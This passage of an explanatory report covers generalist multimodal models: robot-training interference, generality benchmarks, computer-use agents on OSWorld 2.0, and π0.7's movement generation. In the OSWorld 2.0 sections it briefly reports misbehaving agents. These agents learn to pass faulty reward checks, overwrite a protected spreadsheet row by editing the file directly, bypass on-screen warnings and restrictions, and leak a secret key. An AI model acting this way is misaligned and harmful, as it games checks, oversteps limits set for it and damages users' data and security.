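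*Vesta* calls a single generalist "arguably preferable" to combining specialists. The scores support that as engineering advice, since one model that matches several is simpler to run and has fewer hand-offs that can fail. But they are weak evidence of transfer, because the models it was compared with had different training data. A proper control would fine-tune a separate copy of Vesta's starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on each category.

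NVIDIA also tested Vesta on a real two-armed robot, with tasks that required memory, such as counting fruit into a bowl. Adding Vesta as a planner raised the average success rate by 38.3 percentage points over the movement model alone. The movement model has no memory, so the comparison with an unmodified Qwen3-VL planner is more informative. Vesta beat that planner by 25 points, which shows that NVIDIA's extra training improved planning. The test doesn't show whether this improvement required the navigation data or the object-finding data.

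### What robot training erases

Interference is most obvious when developers turn a vision-language model into a robot model. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on robot data alone. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. A model that had only lost the ability to interpret pictures would still get about half the questions right by guessing, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

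The usual remedy is co-training, in which developers mix ordinary questions about images into the robot data. Yu and colleagues tried equal amounts of each and still saw a steep decline. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes large-scale co-training as the most common effective strategy, but adds that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and robot trials. Both can be true if co-training works only with the right mixture. *Actions as Language* instead proposes writing the robot's movements as language, so that the new training data looks more like the data the model has already learned from.

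Larger models can lose much less of their language ability when trained on images and robot data. In *PaLM-E*, the smallest model, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of its performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only 3.9%. Most robot models are closer in size to the 12-billion-parameter model, or even smaller, partly because a robot has to choose its next movement quickly.

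Yu and colleagues' own remedy is to keep two copies of the vision-language model. One stays frozen, and the other learns to control the robot. In every layer, the learning copy uses attention over the keys and values of both:

K = [K_frozen; K_learning], V = [V_frozen; V_learning]

It can therefore draw on the original model's knowledge without overwriting it. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 55.2% with a single 4-billion-parameter model to about 64.5% with the pair. A single model with 8 billion parameters reached only 56.3%, so the extra size doesn't explain the gain.

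In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) found a way to repair robot models after training. They worked with PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and two robot models that Physical Intelligence built from it, π0-FAST and π0.5. PaliGemma answered 53.8% of questions correctly on VQAv2, a standard test about photographs. π0-FAST scored 9.9%, and π0.5 scored 8.2% although it had been co-trained.

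Their method subtracts the original weights of each layer from the robot model's weights and splits the difference into separate directions of change. It then learns how much of each direction to keep:

θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σ_k α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Here θ_VLM stands for the original weights, u_k v_kᵀ is one direction of change and σ_k is its size. The coefficient α_k lies between 0, which undoes that change, and 1, which keeps it in full. The researchers adjust only these coefficients, so the repair takes much less computation than retraining the model.

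For π0.5, the merged model scored 48.7% on VQAv2, close to the original, and kept almost all of its skill with the robot arm. The same method worked less well with π0-FAST, where the merged model scored 28.9% on VQAv2 and average success on the robot tasks fell from 80% to about 71%. Aissi and colleagues suspect that this is because π0-FAST produces words and movements through the same output. When they simply averaged the two sets of weights for π0-FAST, the resulting model completed no robot tasks.

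The π0.5 result shows that one set of weights can hold both language and robot control skills. But recovering π0.5's language skills did not improve its robot control. Its average success on three sets of simulated tasks was 91.3% before the merge and 90.2% after. Yu and colleagues' frozen copy did improve robot control, perhaps because their tests differed more from the training data, which made general knowledge of objects more useful.

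Training on robot data can also teach a model to ignore its instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that models learn to predict movements mainly from images. If every training scene with a cup comes with a request to fetch the cup, a robot model can do well in training without using the request, just as a model can answer many questions about a picture without using the picture. The robot model will then fail when somebody asks for the spoon beside the cup. The remedy is to include demonstrations of different requests in the same scene.

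*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that robot models that learn tasks one after another retain the earlier ones well. Forgetting seems to be worst when training switches from words to movements, rather than from one robot task to the next.

### Testing breadth and scoring synergy

In *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested how well three existing models performed outside their specialities. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, the robot model π0, and Magma, which was trained on data from screens, robots and video. Their benchmark, MultiNet v1.0, covers six kinds of task: recognising objects, reasoning about space, calling software tools, physical common sense, cooperating in a cooking game and controlling robots.

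No model did well on every task. π0 scored near zero on every language task and often repeated the fragment "increa". Magma frequently answered questions with screen coordinates instead of words. All three did badly in the cooking game, where π0 mostly produced the same two of 36 possible joint moves, whatever was happening in the kitchen.

The test itself caused part of π0's collapse. π0's designers had disconnected the part of the model that writes text, so Guruprasad and colleagues copied π0's internal weights into the original PaliGemma model and used that model's text output. Nobody had trained this combination to write. Its failure confirms that robot training had changed the internal weights a great deal, but doesn't show that the model had lost its visual knowledge.

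GPT-5, which had no robot training, had the lowest error at predicting robot movements, but its prompt gave the range and average of the movement values. The test compared predictions with recorded movements, so a model could keep its error fairly low by predicting values near the average, without completing any task. MultiNet measures breadth, but it cannot show whether joint training caused any of the results, because the three models also differ in size, design and training data.

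*On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, General-Level, that rewards synergy between skills instead of average accuracy. The paper applies it to more than 100 models, using a benchmark of over 700 tasks and 325,800 examples. In a talk of the same name, Fei (2025) gives a strict definition of synergy that closely resembles T_A. It requires a model that learns tasks A and B together to do better on each than it would after learning that task alone.

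Checking this directly would mean training a separate comparison model for every task, so General-Level uses a simpler rule. If a generalist beats the best specialist on a task, the scale counts that as synergy. Specialists themselves make up level 1, and the other levels work as follows:

- Level 2 averages a model's scores for understanding and for generating material such as images and sound.
- Level 3 counts only the scores that exceed the best specialist's. A model that comes just short of the specialist on every task gets nothing.
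- Level 4 takes the harmonic mean of the scores for understanding and generation, 2ab/(a + b). A model with 30 for one and 0 for the other gets 0.
- Level 5 requires the model to beat language specialists on language tasks.

Few of the models beat the specialists, and none reached level 5. Fei found that language improved performance with images, video and sound, but that none of these significantly improved performance with language.

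The simpler rule brings back the problem in the cup example, because a generalist can beat a specialist just by being bigger. It can also miss real transfer. If joint training raises a model from 50% to 60% on a task where the best specialist scores 65%, the model gets no credit for that gain under General-Level. Fei accepts that the comparison is unfair to generalists, since the specialists have usually trained on the task being tested, but considers it necessary.

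### Whether language and vision help action

There is strong evidence that starting from pretrained weights helps a model learn to act. Szot and colleagues trained GEA's half-billion-parameter architecture on the same action data with different starting weights. Starting from the pretrained vision-language model, it succeeded on 57.0% of attempts in Habitat Pick and 48.0% in CALVIN, compared with 9.0% and 0.0% from random weights. Pretraining only the language part hardly helped (9.5% and 0.0%), while pretraining only the vision encoder gave 34.5% and 13.0%. Most of the benefit on these tests therefore depended on pretrained vision, though pretraining both parts worked much better than pretraining vision alone.

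*Open X-Embodiment* has a similar result on real robots. A model with 5 billion parameters that started from random weights succeeded in 0% of attempts at skills from another robot's data and 1% of attempts with unfamiliar objects and places. After pretraining on web data, the same design scored 48.7% and 47%. The pretrained models had used far more computing in total, so these comparisons don't meet the strict definition of transfer. But robot demonstrations are so scarce that training on them alone with the same amount of computing would be unlikely to close such a gap.

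These gains come from learning about images and text before learning to move, while the strong claim is about learning everything together. *Open X-Embodiment* found that this made little difference. Keeping web data in the mixture during robot training slightly lowered one score, to 44.4%, and slightly raised the other, to 52%. The best evidence for continued joint training is PaLM-E's large gain, which came when the robot had very few examples of its own.

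### Whether action training helps reasoning

The evidence that training on actions improves video understanding is much weaker. *Magma* (2025) reports that its model, after further fine-tuning on images and text, scored 59.4% on MVBench, a test of video understanding, compared with 43.7% for OpenAI's much older GPT-4V. It did especially well at predicting what people would do next, where practice with actions might be expected to help. On long videos, however, it scored 44.3%, below GPT-4V's 53.5%. Magma also trained on a great deal of video, which alone could account for its gains.

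Vesta allows a closer comparison, because NVIDIA also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, the model Vesta started from. Vesta's average for understanding scenes is 13 points higher, with very large gains on some tests of spatial reasoning. But the score barely changed on ERQA, a general test of reasoning for robots (44.8% to 44.9%), or on RoboSpatial, a test of spatial relations (58.2% to 57.8%). Real-robot data made up 4.3% of the training mixture, while material on spatial understanding and locating objects made up nearly half. The gains probably come more from this material than from training on action.

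None of these experiments isolates a benefit of action data for reasoning, and in several of them reasoning got worse. Large models, frozen copies and careful merging can keep the decline small. To show a benefit, researchers would need to train two identical models with the same amount of compute, add recordings of actions to only one model's training data, and compare their answers to questions unrelated to robots.

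## How agents act through a computer screen

Computer use is where a single model has gone furthest towards replacing specialised components. Today's computer-use agents don't need a separate component to produce actions.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the red cup breaks and its owner tells a computer-use agent, "Order another one like it." The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the request. The screen measures 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, but the harness might shrink the screenshot to 960 × 540 to save tokens. Over the next few steps, the model opens the shop's website and finds the list of past orders, which has a "Buy again" button beside the cup.

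To press the button, the model has to name a point on the screen. It writes the click as text, for example "click (716, 309)", using the same tokens it would use for any other numbers. The harness then converts the point to the scale of the real screen. If the picture is w pixels wide and h high, and the screen is W by H, then

X = x · W / w, Y = y · H / h,

and the mouse goes to (1432, 618). A button that is 40 pixels high on the real screen is only 20 pixels high in the shrunken picture, so a click more than 10 pixels above or below its centre will miss. In a model whose image tokens each cover 28 × 28 pixels, the button is shorter than one token, and the model has to locate it more finely than its own grid.

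After the click, the harness waits for the website to respond and takes another screenshot. The model checks whether the new screen shows the expected result, a basket containing one red cup. If the site has opened a page for a blue cup instead, the model should go back. After placing the order, it should also read the confirmation page, because the order could still have the wrong colour or address.

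As with video, the harness can't keep every screenshot. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness discards the oldest ten whenever twenty have accumulated, but keeps the text. An agent that saw the cup's old price on an early page can use it later only if it wrote the price down. Their agent can also send up to 16 inputs before the next screenshot. This saves time, but if the first click opens the wrong menu, the remaining inputs go to the wrong places.

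### What changed after 2024

In 2024, a model could often identify the right button and still miss it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, an early smartphone agent that could fail this way because of a small error in position.

Developers had two ways to avoid asking the main model for coordinates. One was to draw a numbered box over every button and link, so that the model could answer "7" instead. This worked only for elements that the software had already detected, so the model could not select an arbitrary point in a drawing. The other was to have the main model describe its target in words, such as "the grey button under the red cup", and have a separate model find the coordinates, but any detail missing from the description was lost.

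Aggarwal and Welleck credit three developments with making these aids unnecessary. The first was automatically labelled screenshots. A web page's code lists its buttons, with their names and positions, so a program can open a page, take a screenshot and record where everything is. This gives developers many examples that pair a phrase like "Buy again button" with the correct location. Models have continued to improve at pointing. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate small targets in screenshots of professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

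The second was reinforcement learning in generated software environments. Learning to point does not teach a model to finish a task or recover from a mistake. An automated pipeline can invent a task, put the software into a suitable starting state, let the agent try, and inspect the result. In the cup example, a program would check a test shop's database for an order of one red cup to the right address. The agent is rewarded for the outcome, regardless of the steps it took, and the developers can reset the shop and run many copies at once.

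Making the automatic check reliable is the hard part. An agent trained with a faulty check will learn to do whatever passes it. XLANG Lab, the research group behind the widely used OSWorld benchmark, received about 300 reports of problems with the benchmark, even after four rounds of checks before release. The group concluded that reliable rewards take more human work than it had imagined.

The third was speed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with a faster harness completes tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the existing harness. Some of the gains come from how developers set up the agent. OpenAI's October 2026 customer story *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol* reports that Asana, a work-management company, made its browser agent five times faster and cut its model cost to about $0.47 a run.

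Aggarwal and Welleck do not measure how much each development contributed, and they write as researchers who want robotics to follow the same path. But their account is consistent with the fact that pointing, once the main obstacle, now causes few failures.

### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

The first OSWorld test, from 2024, has 369 tasks in real operating systems. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. In the original evaluation, people scored about 72%. On a corrected version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best system 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results.

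Those scores measure screen use less well than they seem to. The research organisation Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that scripts can replace much of the intended screen use in a further 30%. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. If many of those errors remain, the best systems are already close to the highest meaningful score.

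XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim through an old-fashioned company portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, match emailed receipts to bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another language model. The team hosts its own copies of 31 websites, partly because real ones change and block automated visitors.

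Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, such as whether a particular field contains the correct amount. Ordinary programs check most of them, and a language model's judgement accounts for 11.5% of the total score. The success rate counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of marks earned. An agent that passed 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 89% and a success rate of zero.

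The test reports how long people took to complete the tasks, but not how often they succeeded. Two annotators completed each task before it was added, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often an office worker would complete them without a mistake. The same small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials, documentation and practice, so the tasks are closer to imitations of professional work than to a sample of it.

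In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 a task. It had scored 83.5% on the first OSWorld. Agents failed because they ignored messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it, and only rarely because of problems with clicking or coding. Every model tested spent less than 7% of its effort on noticing and repairing its own mistakes.

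Scores rose quickly over the summer. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access, and the times are simulated. GPT-6 Astra took less than half the median human time of about 96 minutes, but the human time is for completed tasks, while the agent missed more than a quarter of the marks on average.

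Companies usually quote the partial score, whereas Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts the success rate. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, reproduces both for Claude Fable 5.1, with a partial score of 77.9% and a success rate of 41.7%. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's system card for that model used modified tasks and grading, so the figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Even so, the success rate is about twice the best rate from June, though the model still makes at least one error on most tasks.

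### Scores on paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as product design, architecture and animation. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

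| Model | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks (partial score, %) | Remote Labor Index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2 | 21.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5 | 20.8 |

The comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Its OSWorld column also can't be compared directly with the earlier results. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6% on version 2.0 in OpenAI's tests and 79.5% on version 2.1 in Anthropic's table.

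Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 2.1 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on OSWorld 2.1, but it succeeds at almost twice as many freelance projects. This is partly because OSWorld gives partial credit and the freelance index does not. An animation with the right length, format and characters would pass many checkpoints, but a client would still reject it if the characters moved badly. A small improvement can therefore raise the freelance score sharply if it makes many more projects acceptable.

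The two tests also measure different abilities. OSWorld mostly checks whether software has ended up in a specified state, which a program can usually verify. The freelance index measures whether a piece of work is good, and producing good work takes taste and specialist knowledge as well as skill with the software. An agent may complete a project mainly by writing code, with little use of the mouse. The index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is therefore strong evidence that agents can now do a good deal of paid digital work, but weaker evidence of how well they operate software through a screen. Their work still falls short of the professional's standard on nearly three-fifths of the projects.

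### Whether programming interfaces make screens unnecessary

Much software has an application programming interface (API), through which other programs can send it exact commands. An agent could order the cup with a single command containing the product number and address, with no risk of missing a button and no screenshots to pay for. One argument is that developers should therefore give models better interfaces instead of teaching them to use a mouse. Many developers are doing so through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard*, argue that earlier tests of computer-use agents largely overlooked the ability to use such tools, and offer a benchmark that includes both tools and screen actions.

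The usual reply is that somebody has to build each of those connections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the field has been "bottlenecked" by people writing connectors, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Many older and internal programs have no programming interface that an agent could use, but they all have screens. Brockman has an interest in this argument because OpenAI sells a screen-using model, but the expense portal in OSWorld 2.0 is a fair example of the software it concerns.

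Using the screen no longer lowers accuracy much. Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same models the same operations either as on-screen controls or as text commands, in four navigation and object-selection tasks. The models scored higher with the on-screen controls on two tasks and lower on the other two, never by more than four points. The software was specially built and had few controls, so the result may not apply to a crowded spreadsheet. Aggarwal and Welleck also expect the two methods to differ in efficiency.

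The results in *OSWorld 2.0* are more mixed. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the screen. Their partial scores were nearly the same, at 49.5% and 48.9%, and GPT-5.5 used a quarter as many output tokens. But Opus 4.7 completed more tasks, 18.2% against 13.0%. The models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

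In one purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed one of the approvals. Direct edits can bypass warnings and restrictions that often appear on screen. In about a third of the tasks reviewed for these two models, the agent bypassed the visible interface.

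Agents can combine screen actions with typed commands. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent both on OSWorld 2.0, so it can search a folder with a command and use the mouse in programs that can't be controlled any other way. For a general-purpose agent, screen use matters most as a fallback when there is no direct connection to a program.

### How general a screen agent is

Computer-use agents are the best existing support for the strong claim because they are already general across many tasks and settings. GPT-6 Astra scores 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks in 55 professional subfields, including work in software from many industries. However, *OSWorld 2.0* notes that graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the exam's public tasks.

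Generality across embodiments is much narrower, because agents use the same "body" in every program: a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. Software companies have spent decades making their products usable through it, and an agent that learns what a drop-down menu looks like can use that knowledge in thousands of programs. Tests also provide little evidence about generality across people, since only six OSWorld 2.0 tasks focus on asking the user something, and the user is simulated.

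A button on a screen also usually stays in place while the model thinks for ten seconds, unlike a falling cup. OSWorld 2.0 has six tasks in which the screen keeps changing, and one of them shows how much agents depend on a still screen. A promotional pop-up drifts across a travel-booking site. People can close such a pop-up easily, but the agent misses. It locates the close button correctly, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. The click misses by the button's speed times the delay, so at 20 pixels per second and a three-second delay, it is off by 60 pixels, more than the width of most close buttons.

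Partly for this reason, tasks that are quick for people are not reliably easy for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the models tested in June, and 44.4% were hard. Faster models should narrow this gap, but to close it they would need to react within a fraction of a second, which is closer to what robots do.

Being able to reset software helps mainly during training and testing. An agent can fail to order a cup in a copied shop thousands of times, using only computing time, whereas a mistaken order in a real shop goes through. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project with a secret access key still in one of its files. Resetting the test removes the leak, but nobody could take back a real key once others had copied it. OpenAI reports that its models have become much more careful about such actions. On its internal test of computer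 tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

The most important difference for robotics may be in the training data. A web page comes with the name and exact position of every button, so developers could label screenshots automatically. A simulated kitchen can provide the same information about its cups, but a real kitchen cannot. A robot also has to grasp a cup's handle after finding it.

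## How a model produces robot movements

A computer-use agent needs two numbers to click a button. A robot arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven to set its position, and it needs a new set many times a second to lift a cup without spilling it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces these numbers from camera images and an instruction.

### From camera image to motor command

Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a successor to π0.5, in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes robots with up to four cameras: one facing forwards, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. The software shrinks each image to 448 × 448 pixels, and a vision encoder converts it to tokens. The instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints, which the cameras may not show clearly, also become tokens. The model can take in up to six earlier frames from each camera, one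 second apart, which gives it a few seconds of visual memory. The encoder compresses these frames into the same number of tokens as a single image.

From all this, the model computes a series of target angles for the joints. An ordinary controller, which involves no learning, then drives the motors. It measures the actual angle of each joint and applies a turning force of roughly

force = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × speed

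The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and pulls harder the further the joint is from it. The second slows the joint so that it doesn't overshoot. Engineers choose K_p and K_d for each robot. The model can also output a target position for the gripper instead of joint angles, in which case software calculates the angles using standard geometry.

The learned part of the problem is therefore to get from images and words to target positions, and there are two main methods.

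### Movements written as tokens

A language model already outputs tokens, so the simplest method is to write movements as tokens too. Suppose a gripper can travel 500 mm from left to right. Engineers divide this range into 256 equal steps, each about 1.95 mm wide, and give each step its own token. If a demonstrator moved the gripper to 310 mm, the nearest token stands for 309.6 mm. The rounding error is never more than about 1 mm, which is fine for grasping a cup handle but may be too much for fitting a key into a lock. Finer control needs more tokens, such as the second token that Apple's GEA adds as a correction.

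Google's RT-2 made this method well known in 2023. Google took vision-language models trained on web data and trained them further on a mixture of web data and about 130,000 robot demonstrations. Each movement was a string of eight tokens: one to show whether the task was finished, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it should open. Because words and movements were both tokens, the same network and training objective could be used for both.

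The main drawback was speed. The largest RT-2 produced only one to three commands a second, so a falling cup could hit the floor between commands. A smaller network helps, but a language model still generates tokens one at a time. A two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers for each of 50 steps would need 700 tokens for one second of movement. Later methods such as FAST, which gave π0-FAST its name, shorten the sequence by using the fact that a joint's position changes little between steps.

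### Turning noise into a movement

The second method adds a separate network, the action head, which outputs exact numbers for a whole stretch of movement at once. Physical Intelligence trains its action heads by flow matching. Let a be the list of numbers that describes a demonstrated movement, and let ε be a list of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

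x_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. As τ increases, x_τ travels in a straight line from one to the other with a constant velocity of a − ε. The head learns to predict that velocity from the mixture, the value of τ and the information from the cameras and the prompt, c. Training minimises the average squared error

‖v_θ(x_τ, τ, c) − (a − ε)‖²

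When the robot is working, the software has no demonstrated movement to start from, so it starts from fresh noise. The head predicts a velocity, and the software moves the numbers a short way in that direction. Repeating this for several rounds, five in π0.7, turns the noise into a usable movement. For a single number with a noise value of −2 and a correct value of 10, the velocity is 12. With perfect predictions, each of the five rounds would add a fifth of that, taking the number from −2 to 0.4, 2.8, 5.2, 7.6 and finally 10.

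Training the head to predict 10 directly can cause problems because people perform the same task in different ways. If half of the demonstrators hold a cup by the handle on its left and half by the rim on its right, a network trained to minimise squared error on the final position will predict a point between the two, and the robot may knock the cup over. With flow matching, some noise values lead to the handle and others to the rim. Token models can also represent both options by giving each a high probability, but they have to round the numbers and output them in sequence.

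π0.7 combines the two methods. Its main part is a version of Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, and its action head has another 860 million. During training, the vision-language model learns to predict movements as FAST tokens. The action head draws on that model's internal activations, but the head's own errors do not adjust the vision-language model, because Ai and colleagues find that training on tokens is more stable. π0.7 is therefore less unified than Pelican-Unify, in which every error changes the shared parts. It still learns perception and movement together, but only through the tokens.

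### Why robots move in chunks

The action head outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the model produces at once. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots run at 50 steps a second, so one chunk covers one second of movement.

Chunks make it possible to use a fairly large model. On an NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre chip, π0.7 takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to compute its output, depending on the prompt. Without chunks, the robot would need a new output every 20 milliseconds, one for each step. Chunks also make movements smoother. A model that chose each step separately could start towards the cup's handle, then switch to the rim and waver between them. Because the model makes fewer decisions with chunks, the small errors of imitation learning also have fewer chances to build up.

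Chunks slow the robot's reactions, because a chunk can't reflect anything that happens after the robot captured the images. Ai and colleagues limit this delay by having the robot carry out only the first 15 or 25 steps before the model starts on a new chunk. If a cup slips just after the robot captures its images, a robot that carries out 15 steps captures the next images 0.3 seconds later, and the new movements can take another 0.13 seconds to arrive. The total, 0.43 seconds, is about as long as a cup takes to fall from a kitchen counter. With 25 steps, the total is 0.63 seconds. The company's heavier industrial arms run at only 20 steps a second, so on them even 15 steps take 0.75 seconds.

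The robot keeps moving while the model computes, so the first few steps of a new chunk are already out of date when it arrives. Switching to the new chunk suddenly could jerk the arm. To prevent this, the developers simulate delays of up to 12 steps during training and give the model the movements the robot is already committed to, so it learns to continue smoothly from them.

### What goes into π0.7's prompts

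Earlier π models received little more than a short description of the task, such as "clean the kitchen". π0.7's prompts can also include the current subtask ("open the fridge door"), notes on how well the task was done, and pictures of the intended result.

The notes let the developers train on poor data. They trained π0.7 on data from many kinds of robot, videos of people and material from the web, as well as failed demonstrations and recordings of earlier models at work. A model that imitated all of this would be mediocre. The developers therefore note each robot recording's length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake in the segment. When π0.7 is running, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed reached by only the fastest 15% of recordings.

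Ai and colleagues trained eight models on laundry data to test whether the notes helped. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them, and trained one model with notes and one without on each set. Performance with notes kept improving as the data grew, even though the data's average quality fell, whereas adding the weaker recordings without notes could make the model worse. This is one of the cleaner experiments on π0.7 because the models in each pair differed only in the notes.

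The notes also helped π0.7 learn from specialists. Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to train separate models to make espresso, fold boxes and fold laundry. π0.7 matched their success rates without further training for those tasks, and it folded more boxes and laundry per hour. It did significantly worse on all the tasks when the researchers removed either the notes or the recordings of earlier models, including the specialists. One general model can therefore replace several specialists, but π0.7 needed data from those specialists to do so.

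The pictures in the prompt, called subgoal images, show how the scene should look a few seconds later from several of the robot's cameras. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle, for example, shows where to grip it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. The images come from a separate world model, here a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show once the robot has finished a subtask. This model has 14 billion parameters and started as a general image generator, so it contributes knowledge from the web that the robot data lacks. Producing a set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, and the model makes a new set at least every four seconds while the robot keeps moving. With subgoal images, the full system therefore needs at least five data-centre chips to control one robot.

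### Following new instructions

Ai and colleagues designed two tests that a robot model would fail if it relied on the scene alone. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The first test's instruction was to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In the second test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the team had only collected data on moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests, but it needed the subgoal images to succeed on the microwave task.

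The researchers also varied the wording while keeping the job much the same. All three models could follow "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was much better at requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and it improved further with subgoal images. Gao and colleagues had found that none of the tests of the original π0 changed only the instruction, and this test fills part of that gap. But the requests still came from the researchers, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would understand people in an ordinary household.

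A broader test used four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In 14 scenarios, π0.7 received three to six instructions in a row for jobs such as tidying up and wiping spills. It again did much better than its predecessors. The score was the share of individual instructions followed correctly, which is more lenient than requiring the whole sequence to be correct. A model that followed 90% of instructions, with independent errors, would complete a sequence of six without a mistake only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

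Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

### Folding laundry with an unfamiliar robot

The most precise result for π0.7 is about how well it generalizes across different robot bodies. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a small robot with two light arms, and none on a much larger robot with two heavy UR5e industrial arms. π0.7 had already learned other tasks on the larger robot, but folding with it was new.

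π0.7 folded T-shirts on the UR5e with a success rate of 80%. A shirt counted only if it received full marks. Each fold had to be within five inches (13 cm) of the intended line, and the finished shirt needed the top score for neatness. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who control robots from a distance, attempted the same task. They had folded shirts with the smaller robot but never with the UR5e, and had no practice beforehand. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. They did somewhat better on partial progress, with 90.9% against π0.7's 85.6%.

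The model also changed its technique. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of the larger arms. Replaying the recorded movements would not have produced this grip, so the result is good evidence that some skill carries over from one robot to another.

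The claim that π0.7 matches human experts is weaker. Ai and colleagues describe only 30 human attempts, three per person, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points. A rate of 80.6% is also impossible with exactly 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. The operators had to control heavy, unwieldy arms from a distance and would probably have improved with an hour's practice. The comparison shows π0.7 performs about as well as an expert who is new to this robot. That is useful to a company that wants to avoid collecting demonstrations on the robot, but it doesn't mean π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person does by hand.

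π0.7's gain over older models depended on how different the training and test robots were. π0.5 and π0.6 also transferred well when the task was setting a table and the training data came from several kinds of robot. π0.7's advantage was largest when the test robot needed a different strategy. In one case, the training robot had used one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put shirts into it, while the test robot had only one arm.

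### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence's main claim is that π0.7 shows early signs of "compositional generalization", the ability to combine skills learned separately into something new. Language models do this when they translate a sentence and put the result in a data format, even if they have never seen the two done together. The company's best-known example for robots is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer.

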